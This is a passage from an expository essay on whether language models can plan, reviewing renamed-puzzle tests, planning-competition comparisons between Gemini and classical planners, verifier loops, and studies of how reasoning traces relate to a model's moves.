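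A small, constant error rate, like that of a person writing out states by hand, can also cause a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks but only about 2% of the time with twelve, using the same method. Such errors are a weakness in a planner, but they don't show that the model fails to understand larger puzzles. They also don't explain the shorter traces.

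Another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, had a more basic flaw. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that N pairs can cross in a boat with k places only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three places for all the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs had no valid plan for a model to find.

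### Does a collapse show retrieval?

The retrieval argument depends on the assumption that new names make no difference to a planner. This is true of classical planners, because they treat every name as an arbitrary label, but a planner that understands words can use their meanings. If you know that the objects are blocks, you know that they form towers, that a block can't be in two towers, and that you have to take a tower apart to reach the bottom. In Mystery Blocksworld, you have to work all this out from the rules about craving and harmony.

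Without this knowledge, a solver loses a good source of heuristics and searches more slowly, but it is still searching. People also take far longer to solve a reworded Tower of Hanoi. The 50 people in Valmeekam and colleagues' study saw only the plain version of Blocksworld, so we don't know how many could have solved the renamed one.

o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words, although neither kind of name gives useful information about the problem. Long random strings may be harder to read, tell apart and copy correctly. The difference could also come from the new prompt format used for the random-string problems, or from o1-preview having seen Mystery Blocksworld in training.

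Valmeekam and colleagues have a good reply to the point about lost knowledge. They gave GPT-4 a key to the new names, explaining for example that "craves" means "is on top of" and "harmony" means an empty hand, and suggested that it translate the problem back into blocks. Its score rose only to 10%, compared with 35% on the plain version. So GPT-4 made little use of the knowledge even when it had it. Its errors might still have come from the translation rather than the planning, since it had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back.

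The argument also assumes that planning and retrieval are the only possibilities. Suppose someone writes a program that follows the Blocksworld policy described earlier and locates the blocks by looking for the word "on". It will solve every plain problem and none of the renamed ones, without retrieving a similar plan. Its rule is general, but it works with only one vocabulary. A language model could likewise have learned rules about stacking that depend on the usual words.

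The format of a plan can matter as much as the names. When Belcamino and colleagues trained another copy of their model to write the same plans without step numbers and brackets, it scored 4% in Blocksworld, down from 90% with them. Yet another copy, which used the same compact format but was trained partly with rewards for plans that VAL accepted, scored 92%. A model's score can therefore collapse because of how it was trained to write its answer, even when all the names are familiar.

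So a collapse after renaming shows that a model depends on the wording, but not why. Other evidence makes retrieval plausible for GPT-4. It failed almost two-thirds of the plain problems too. Valmeekam and colleagues also checked its plans under much more lenient rules, ignoring all preconditions and everything that an action makes false. For each part of the goal that isn't already true, a plan then only has to include a step that brings it about, in any order. About 39% of its plans still failed, so these plans were missing needed steps and didn't just have the right ones in the wrong order. We would expect this if GPT-4 was producing text that resembled a plan.

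Success on a renamed problem can also be misleading, because a model might recognize the puzzle. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gives an example from a Google model's summary of its reasoning. The problem listed which block was on which, in no particular order, and the model quickly began to describe the blocks as stacks. The researchers thought it probably knew to do this from other Blocksworld problems, so they reformulated the puzzle to make it harder to recognize.

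A model that detects that "craves" behaves like "is on top of" has done something impressive, like a person who realizes that the puzzle about monsters and globes has the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi. This counts as coping with new names under the generalization criterion. But if the model then uses a familiar method for stacking blocks, we still don't know whether it could solve an unfamiliar problem.

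### What a fair test would require

A fair test of generalization would use domains whose rules nobody had published before the test. The names should be short and easy to tell apart, so that reading isn't the main difficulty. Researchers should run a classical planner on every problem to check that it has a solution, which would have caught the impossible river crossings. The plans should be short enough to write out, or the models should be allowed to answer with a program that generates the moves.

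The researchers would also need to check whether a model can predict what the actions do. PlanBench already has a task for this, in which the model is given a sequence of actions and describes the resulting state. GPT-4 got only 31.8% of these right, even with the plain names. A model that can't predict the results of actions can't look ahead reliably, so its bad plans may be due to a poor world model. If it predicts them well and still can't find a plan, the problem is more likely to be in how it chooses actions. Belcamino and colleagues' results on Rover and Briefcase suggest this second kind of failure, because the model seldom attempted impossible actions.

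People should take the same test, with the same wording and enough time to get used to the rules, since they too can do badly at first when an easy puzzle is reworded.

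## Frontier models against competition planners

GPT-4 was far from meeting the success criterion, which requires only that a system reliably produce valid plans. The newest models that Corrêa and colleagues tested solve about as many competition problems as the best classical planners, so they are a better test of whether success is enough to count as planning.

### The contest

The eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems for each, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The models received the rules and the problem in PDDL, with solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt per problem and couldn't use tools such as a planner or a program. The validator VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per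 problem.

The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for plans that don't have to be the shortest.

| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange up to 477 blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with several robots | 25 | 18 | 21 |
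| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total (of 360) | | 245 | 231 | 234 |

DecStar, which won the track for fast planning, solved 227 tasks. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that many studies use for comparison, solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the plans are very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote in Miconic.

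Gemini's lead of 11 problems is small enough that a different set of problems could reverse it. The differences between domains are much larger. Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, and in the other six domains it solved 156 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 181. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of actions. In Spanner, for instance, picking up every spanner before going to the gate solves much of the problem. With such a rule, a model can write a long plan with little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the rule of putting every block on the table and rebuilding from there.

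Replacing every name with a random string lowered GPT-5's score from 205 to 152, but Gemini's only from 245 to 231. Retrieval of familiar text can't easily explain that many successes. However, Gemini's reasoning traces show that it regularly recognized four of the domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, and it might then have used methods it already knew.

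Recognizing the domains doesn't seem to explain most of Gemini's success. It solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). But Google's public interface provides only summaries of the traces, so Gemini may have recognized more domains than the summaries show. All eight domains were also public before the test, so this isn't the test with unpublished rules described in the previous section.

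The version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun with newer models. *PlanningBench* (2026), which uses a different set of planning problems, gives the newer GPT-5.4 about 63 points out of 100 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 53. The best score on the competition problems would therefore probably be higher today.

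### What the scores leave out

Coverage doesn't measure the computing resources a system uses. The planners run on a single processor core and, when they succeed, typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. It's unclear how many more problems the planners would solve with equal resources, because the number of states can grow so quickly that a thousand times more computing helps only a little.

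Coverage also counts any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

Finally, coverage does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A classical planner that runs out of time or memory returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed. A language model may return an invalid plan. VAL removed such plans from the count, but a user without a verifier would have had to find them, and they can look convincing. In the study of plan length described below, Gemini 3 Pro returned an invalid plan of 455 steps for a problem whose shortest solution was also 455 steps.

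### What "reliably" can mean

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 65%, so each failed on about a third. Calling that reliable sets a lower standard than we use for trains or brakes. But if it isn't reliable, we can't use the success criterion to show that even a competition planner like Scorpion Maidu plans.

But these percentages depend on which problems the researchers chose. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks. If they had all had five, both systems would presumably have solved nearly all of them, and if they had all had 400, both scores would probably have been much lower. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular range of problems. Scorpion Maidu is reliable on Miconic problems like these and Gemini on Spanner problems, since each solved all 45, but neither is reliable on Sokoban. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues,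 2026) found that reasoning models did consistently worse even on simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution took more than 25 moves. We can judge people's planning the same way, since Maya plans errands reliably but would fail at an airline's timetable.

Reliability can also mean failing predictably. In the study of plan length, LAMA solved the easiest problems in each series and none of the harder ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with towers about 210, 250 and 290 blocks high but failed at 230 and 270. A user can therefore learn where LAMA's limit is, but has to check every plan Gemini produces near its own limit.

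A reliable planner should also recognize when no plan exists, which coverage doesn't measure. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely did this, although they almost never called a solvable task impossible. An earlier study that their paper cites found that o1-preview recognized only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

The word "reliably" in the success criterion seems to have two purposes. The first is to exclude luck, and a 68% success rate is more than enough for that. A program that picked randomly among three options at each of 20 steps would find a particular plan about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and many of the plans here are far longer. The second is to ensure that we can depend on the system, and the success rate this requires varies with the harm a bad plan would do. A system could succeed too often for luck to explain it and still be too unreliable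 to run a hospital. Only the first purpose has much to do with whether a system plans, and a lookup machine could meet it too.

### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind examined how close a model's plans come to the shortest possible. For *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they gave Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 174 Blocksworld problems in four series. One series had taller and taller towers, one had more and more towers, and one increased everything at once. In most of these problems, a few target blocks lie buried in different towers, and the goal is to stack them on one another. The shortest plan then has

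2 × (blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (targets − 1)

steps, counting lifting a block and setting it down separately. In the smallest problem of the combined series, block 3 has to go on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps. In the fourth series, each tower contained two targets, which makes the shortest plan harder to find.

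| Series | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest plans | LAMA, valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything increases | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More towers | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Two targets per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

The paper's summary says that the models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", which is true of the first two series if we ignore the problems that Gemini failed. Overall, Gemini solved 61 of the 174 problems, 43 of them with the shortest possible plan. With 34 towers and one target in each, its plan had 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

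Gemini clearly beat LAMA, but the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' study. A planner using A*, which guarantees a shortest plan, solved almost nothing in that time. The first three series are also easy once you see that you can clear each target and then stack the targets in order. No block ever has to wait on the table because another is in its way. Programs written specifically for Blocksworld solved much larger problems in the 1990s. It is impressive that Gemini exploited a structure that two general-purpose planners did not, but this doesn't show that Gemini is better at search.

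The series with two targets per tower supports this interpretation. The shortest plans in this series put some blocks straight onto the new tower as soon as they are free. Gemini's valid plans were usually 25% to 35% longer than necessary, as if it were still using a simpler method. With 12 towers, its plan had 182 steps, compared with 260 for LAMA's and a minimum of 152.

The researchers consider two explanations of how Gemini does this. The first is that it simulates a procedure step by step in its reasoning trace, using the text as working memory. In the published example, the trace lists the blocks above each target and then the moves that clear them. The trace's length is also proportional to the plan's, at about 47 tokens per step. The second explanation is that the model's activations represent the towers as something like a map. The problem lists which block is on which in scrambled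 order, and a map would let the model find the right tower without going through the whole list.

The researchers think their evidence strongly supports the first explanation, but they saw only summaries of the traces, for one model and one domain. They couldn't examine activations, and the earlier work behind the idea of a map found maps only for graphs the model had learned in training. The steady 47 tokens per step also fits a model that applies a rule and writes out the result. If Gemini were comparing many alternatives, we would expect the trace to grow faster than the plan. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out that the model is repeatedly applying a pattern.

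In the reformulated problems, the task is to detach and attach the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini solved about as many of these as of the originals, including 14 of the 33 in the combined series. Its method therefore doesn't depend on the usual vocabulary, but it could still be a rule.

### Which part plans when a verifier is attached?

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models should plan only as part of a larger system, which they call *LLM-Modulo*. The model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check strict requirements, as VAL does with preconditions and goals. Others judge style and can themselves be language models. If a strict critic rejects the plan, a controller turns the criticism into a new prompt and the model revises the plan. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error or a list of all the errors. The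 system returns a plan only when every strict critic accepts it.

The feedback experiment in the previous section used GPT-4 and VAL in a loop of this kind. The loop worked well in Blocksworld and badly in Mystery Blocksworld, and its success rate reached 70% in Logistics. On a travel-planning benchmark, ten rounds of criticism raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold from 0.7%.

Every plan the system returns is valid according to VAL's description of the problem, even in Mystery Blocksworld. This soundness is a property of the whole system, since GPT-4 alone returns many invalid plans and VAL alone returns no plans at all. If the controller returned the last proposal after 15 rounds even though VAL had rejected it, the system would no longer be sound, although GPT-4 and VAL would be unchanged.

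The loop's ability to find plans depends mostly on GPT-4. Suppose a program that chose at random from the 31 legal three-move sequences replaced GPT-4 on the three-block problem. It would have a 39% chance of finding the one sequence that reaches the goal within 15 attempts. On problems with long plans, it would almost never succeed. VAL is equally accurate whatever the names are, so the loop's poor results in Mystery Blocksworld must come from GPT-4's proposals and its use of the feedback.

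In Corrêa and colleagues' study, VAL did not help find the plans. The models had one attempt and received no feedback, so Gemini had written each of its 245 valid plans before VAL checked it. Gemini would have written the same plans without VAL, though we might not know which of its answers were valid. It would be strange to say that Gemini planned only because someone checked its answers afterwards.

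Credit is harder to assign when the critics do more. Kambhampati and colleagues allow critics to suggest changes, and these critics can be based on planners. A critic that suggests moving C to the table first has done part of the planning, and one that supplies a complete new plan has done all of it.

We judge people in much the same way. Suppose Maya lists her errands in order, works out the times on paper and finds that she would reach the post office too late, so she moves the parcel higher on the list. She has planned, even if she couldn't have done it without the paper. If her husband notices the mistake and she fixes it, she has planned with help, but if he rewrites the list, the plan is mostly his. Choosing the steps seems to matter more than checking them.

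Maya at least checks her own list, while LLM-Modulo leaves the checking to VAL because Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 did it badly. In their tests on graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Criticizing its own answers made its results worse because it rejected correct ones. GPT-4 with VAL is therefore like someone who has useful ideas but needs another person to spot the mistakes. We would probably still call that person a planner, though a poor one.

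In two studies, external aids gave most models little or no help with planning. Huang and colleagues gave small models files for listing the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends, much as breadth-first search does. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate than with ordinary written reasoning. Monti and colleagues gave reasoning models tools that check and solve PDDL problems, but the models' Sokoban results improved only modestly. A solver can't help much if the model describes the puzzle incorrectly, though Monti and colleagues suspect a deeper limitation in the models.

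### The case that success is not enough

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that models such as GPT-5 can approach LAMA's coverage on existing domains, but object that the models still do worse when the names in a domain change and need vastly more computation. A model also solves each problem separately, so none of its work carries over to the next. This is one reason they prefer using models to build planners, by writing search code, a PDDL description for an existing planner, or a policy for a whole domain.

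Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp took this approach themselves in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), where they had a language model write Python heuristics for a classical planner. Every plan the planner returns is correct, even if the heuristic is bad. Seipp gave a talk titled "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners" at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

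*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee than VAL's approval, which covers only one plan. A language model writes a program for a whole domain and a proof that the program solves every valid problem in it. A separate proof checker then verifies the proof, so the guarantee still comes from outside the model.

These are good reasons to choose a planner with guarantees when mistakes have serious consequences, but weaker reasons to deny that Gemini plans. Scorpion Maidu wasn't complete under the test's limits either. Gemini with VAL attached is sound and solves 245 problems, so someone who requires only soundness would have to accept the combination as a planner or object to how Gemini finds its plans.

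The second objection relies on the search criterion, and coverage can't show whether Gemini meets it. It could have solved the same 245 problems by comparing alternatives in its reasoning trace or by applying a good rule in each domain.

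## Reasoning models that write out their look-ahead

Reading a reasoning model's trace is not enough to tell whether the model compares alternatives. The trace often contains passages like "if I play here, they have to block there", but a system can write out a search and then decide on some other basis. Maya could draw up two complete schedules for Monday and then pick the one that starts at the nearest shop. Anyone who found her notes would assume she had compared the two.

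### Turning traces into trees

Chen and colleagues looked for this gap in four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. They ran a tournament of 27 models, counting a few twice because they played at two levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies provide only summaries of the traces, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces.

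GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree. For example, the trace "If I take the center, they can block on the left or on the right. The edge is also possible" becomes a tree with two first moves, center and edge, with two replies under the center and none under the edge. A tree's breadth is its number of first moves, here two, and its depth is the length of its longest line, here two plies.

To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases and usually differed by a single move in the rest. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases.

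The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, with individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The estimate for people was four to six plies, though it came from a different method.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The clearest case is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which played at both medium and high effort. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often, and since the network was the same, the extra deliberation must have helped. It's less clear that the extra search was the reason, because the models also use their traces to work out where the pieces are. In the hand-checked traces, a simple program found 18.1 squares mentioned per trace, while the person checking them marked only 6.3 moves as under consideration.

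Chen and colleagues found that breadth predicted a model's win rate, but depth made no detectable difference once they controlled for breadth. They could easily have missed a moderate benefit of depth, because they had only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

### Two ways to use a tree

A player can have a deep tree and ignore most of it. In the following example, each score is an estimate of how good a position is for the player about to move, and the trace includes two replies to each first move.

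| First move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Edge | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Under the *full-tree rule*, the player assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. The center is worth 1 and the edge 3, so the player chooses the edge. (In a deeper tree, each position gets the highest value among its next positions if it is the player's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.) Under the *myopic rule*, the player looks only at the position right after each first move. The center is worth 6 and the edge 4, so the player chooses the center. The center's value could drop after the reply if, for instance, taking it makes three in a row but lets the opponent block and threaten to win with the same piece.

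Real players don't always choose the move with the highest value, so Chen and colleagues turned the values into probabilities:

P(move) = e^V(move) / (sum of e^V over all the first moves in the tree)

In the example, the myopic rule gives the center a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it 12%. The researchers fitted both rules to each model's games, adjusting how much patterns such as three in a row counted toward the scores. They left out one model that produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule fitted the moves better for all 13 others. When the two rules predicted different moves, only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was right on 512. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

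The researchers also tried a compromise, in which

value = (1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × lowest value among the replies

Setting γ = 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting γ = 1 gives the full-tree rule. At γ = 0.5, the center and the edge are both worth 3.5. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

The scores might be wrong for positions far from the present one, in which case using the deeper part of the tree would make the predictions worse even if the models did rely on it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them, including both versions of GPT-OSS-120B. So some models may give the opponent's replies a little weight.

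The trees did help predict moves. A rule that scored every legal move did worse than the myopic rule, which scores only the moves in the tree. So the models' choice of which moves to consider mattered, even if most of what they wrote about the consequences didn't.

### Removing passages from the trace

A good fit doesn't prove that a model uses a particular rule, so Chen and colleagues also intervened on the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace with the moves it discussed. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, returned the shortened trace to the model that wrote it and had that model choose a move at once. In every condition they deleted the final decision so that the model couldn't just copy it. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

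| Also deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs about first moves only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The branch, except paragraphs about first moves only or replies only | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting everything about the chosen move often changed the decision, so these traces do influence what the model chooses. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which describes inserting hints into the traces of three open models, supports the same general point. But restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no difference once those about first moves had been restored.

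This supports the myopic reading, but less strongly than it appears, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move can still contain a verdict, such as "the center looks strong". The model may have reached that verdict by considering the replies, and deleting them afterwards wouldn't change the verdict. The fitted rules avoid this problem because they predict the move itself. If the replies had shaped the verdict, the full-tree rule should have predicted the move better.

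Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may be unable to combine values that are spread over a long text, or they may use the deeper moves in a way that neither rule describes. Ignoring those moves may even be sensible, since a player who often loses track of the pieces when imagining three moves ahead does well to rely on the position after one move.

These results all come from a single game, and all the models are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results may not carry over to Blocksworld, where there is no opponent and a plan has to be correct through its last step.

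### Words that describe a search of the wrong maze

In a later position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025, revised 2026), Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating traces as thoughts. Training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, whatever the trace contains. Traces sound human because the models learned from human writing. A person who says "aha" has usually just had an insight, but when a model writes "aha", the only change is one more word in its input. Treating traces as thoughts can do harm. In one of the group's studies, people accepted more wrong answers when they could see the trace or a summary of it.

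Kambhampati and colleagues agree that traces improve the answers and that some passages may correspond to real reasoning, but they argue that users can't rely on that correspondence. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report the experiment that best supports this view. English traces are hard to check, so they trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes and to write their traces in a formal notation. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of A* searching it and the resulting path. The record listed every square A* considered, so a program could replay it and detect any illegal step.

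The researchers trained a second network on swapped records, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search record of an unrelated maze. On mazes without loops, a network trained on paths alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the network trained with correct records and 83.3% for the one trained with swapped records. On mazes with randomly placed walls, swapping the records raised the success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%. None of the paths from the networks trained on swapped records came with a valid search record.

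So writing out a search can greatly improve a network's performance even when the network does not find its path through that search. The extra text might help by giving the network more steps in which to compute, and any real search would then happen in its activations, as in the Sokoban agent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the improvement depends on a consistent pattern in the training text.

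But the swapped network had to learn to do without the content of its records, since they contained nothing useful. A network trained on correct records might well use them. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of such a network's valid paths came with a fully valid record, but the link was weaker in other tests. When a network trained on correct records was given mazes that required longer searches than those in its training, only about half of its valid paths came with a fully valid record. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised another network's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The check is strict, though, and a record with one illegal step may still contain a lot of useful search. To find out whether these networks use their records, researchers would have to change a record and see whether the path changes.

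Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used a different test on small language models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, that they had trained to write some reasoning before each move in tic-tac-toe. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the outcomes of corresponding moves, so a model that compares outcomes should usually choose the move that corresponds to its original choice. The models did so only about 57% of the time, though some of the mismatches could be choices between equally good moves, which are common in tic-tac-toe.

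### When a problem requires more look-ahead

If written look-ahead guides a model's choices, the model should cope when a problem requires more of it. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested this with proofs. A small problem of this kind would be:

- Every baker is a runner, and every baker is a singer.
- Every runner is a painter, and every singer is a gardener.
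- Ann is a baker. What is the next step in proving that she is a gardener?

The next step could be either that Ann is a runner or that she is a singer. Finding that only the singer leads to the gardener takes two rounds of breadth-first search through the facts, so this problem has a look-ahead of 2. The researchers generated problems with a look-ahead of up to 800 and between 2 and 16 possible next steps, using invented words in place of the professions.

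DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 did well at small look-aheads, but their accuracy began to collapse somewhere between a look-ahead of 10 and one of 64. It settled near chance, which was 50% with two possible steps and 25% with four. At a look-ahead of 300 or more, o3 still wrote long traces but did no better than chance. When the models had to find a whole path through a network of numbered points, where a guess hardly ever succeeds, their accuracy fell to about zero.

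This is only partly a failure of search. Accuracy also fell on long chains with no branches, where a solver only has to find the next link in a shuffled list. When the links were in order, all the models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues also read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them it had overlooked a link it needed partway along, and in 5 it had missed a branch at the start. R1 was following the links, but it lost the right branch by misreading the list. A person searching a long list by hand would make the same kind of mistake. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones can probably look further ahead before they fail.

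### The look-ahead has to affect the choice

A trace can appear to meet the search criterion even if nothing in it influences the decision. The criterion must therefore also require that the look-ahead affect the choice, as Bush and colleagues require of plans inside a network.

The look-ahead can matter even when it doesn't change the choice. If Maya compares two schedules and keeps the one she thought of first, her comparison still matters if she would have switched had the other turned out better. For a reasoning model, one could rewrite the trace so that the reply that ruined a move no longer works, then see whether the model plays that move. This would be a more direct test than deleting paragraphs, because the move and its replies would still be in the text and only the outcome would differ.

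By this standard, the models in Chen and colleagues' study search, but mostly only one move deep. They consider several moves and seem to compare the resulting positions, much like the version of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network that scored the position after each legal move. The longer lines in their traces provide little or no further evidence that they plan. We can't yet tell whether the same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because outside researchers see only a summary of its trace and so can't edit the trace itself.

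## Which criteria are principled and which would exclude people

We can choose between the five criteria by asking four questions about each. This gives us better grounds than ending the dispute by defining planning as whatever Scorpion Maidu does, or as whatever Gemini 3.1 Pro does.

- Does it apply equally to people and machines? If one impossible step shows that a language model can't plan, then a person who makes the same mistake can't plan either.
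- Would its supporters keep it whatever the verdict? A criterion is suspect if researchers adopt it only after seeing which systems would pass.
- Does it explain or predict anything beyond the score we already have?
- Can researchers check whether a system meets it?

Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM that nothing in the training or use of language models suggests they can do principled reasoning. But his group also tested the models, and it described o1 as an approximate reasoner after o1 did better on renamed problems. The results therefore affected the group's judgment, which they could not have done if the argument from training and use were enough to decide the question.

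### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that we should compare people with machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they probably know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. Firestone calls a comparison *species-fair* if it allows for such limits. Researchers can give the machine a human limit, give people the machine's limit, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

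For example, some image-recognition networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label a certain striped pattern "crossword puzzle". People choosing their own labels wouldn't do this, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar restriction, the participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later challenged their analysis, although its reanalysis still found above-chance agreement in at least some of the data.

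Some comparisons of planning are unfair because they measure people and language models differently. Chen and colleagues measured planning depth in language models from the models' written moves, but used a fitted program to estimate it in people. The gap between the two might shrink if researchers used the same method for both.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract is unsuited to speech. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been. The key to the new names in Mystery Blocksworld removed a similar obstacle for GPT-4, but it still failed most of the problems.

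Firestone admits that a test with further accommodations might always reveal an ability that seemed to be missing, but argues that each fair test leaves fewer superficial explanations for a failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of being unfair to language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. In one study they discuss, models did worse on letter puzzles when the researchers changed the order of the alphabet. The new version also required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly, so the worse results may not show that they couldn't reason by analogy.

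To distinguish a failure of planning from a side issue, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from parts of the system that also explain its successes. On this view, trouble reading long random strings is a side issue in a test of planning. Memory is harder to classify, because a planner has to keep future states in mind. They treat the lack of pen and paper as a side issue for a student doing mathematics, but memory also helps explain the success of a student who solves the problem mentally. Excusing every failure of memory may therefore excuse some failures of planning.

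The other unfairness, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a machine's method because it differs from ours. A network that has learned a general way of adding can add, even if no person adds that way. They argue that human abilities can tell us what to look for without being requirements. This is their reply to the objection that people are our only undisputed example of thinking with language, so we have no other standard.

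A stronger objection is that planning, unlike addition, may be partly defined by the process used. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 = 56 gets the right answer without working it out. Asking whether a system works out its plan isn't chauvinism, as long as the system doesn't have to do it the way a human would. Breadth-first search, for example, meets the search criterion even though hardly anyone plans a day of errands that way.

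### The eight cases

In this table, "in part" means a system meets part of a criterion or meets it on only some problems. A system meets the success criterion if it succeeds too often for luck to explain.

| Case | Search | Guarantee | Generalization | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner (Scorpion Maidu) | meets | in part | meets | meets | meets |
| People | in part | fails | in part | meets | meets |
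| Chess network trained on Stockfish's values | not known | fails | in part | not known | meets |
| Sokoban agent | meets | fails | in part | meets | meets |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymes | not known | fails | in part | in part | not known |
| GPT-4 on renamed puzzles | not known | fails | fails | not known | fails |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition problems | not known | fails | in part | meets | meets |
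| Reasoning models playing four-in-a-row | in part | fails | not known | not known | not known |

Scorpion Maidu gets only "in part" for guarantees because it isn't complete under limits on time and memory.

Gemini's "meets" for goals is based on its outputs, since nobody outside Google has examined its activations. Each Blocksworld problem has its own goal, and Gemini's valid plans put the blocks in the order that goal requires, so the goal must have influenced the steps. The chess network's goal is always to win, so researchers can't change it and see what happens.

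### Guarantees

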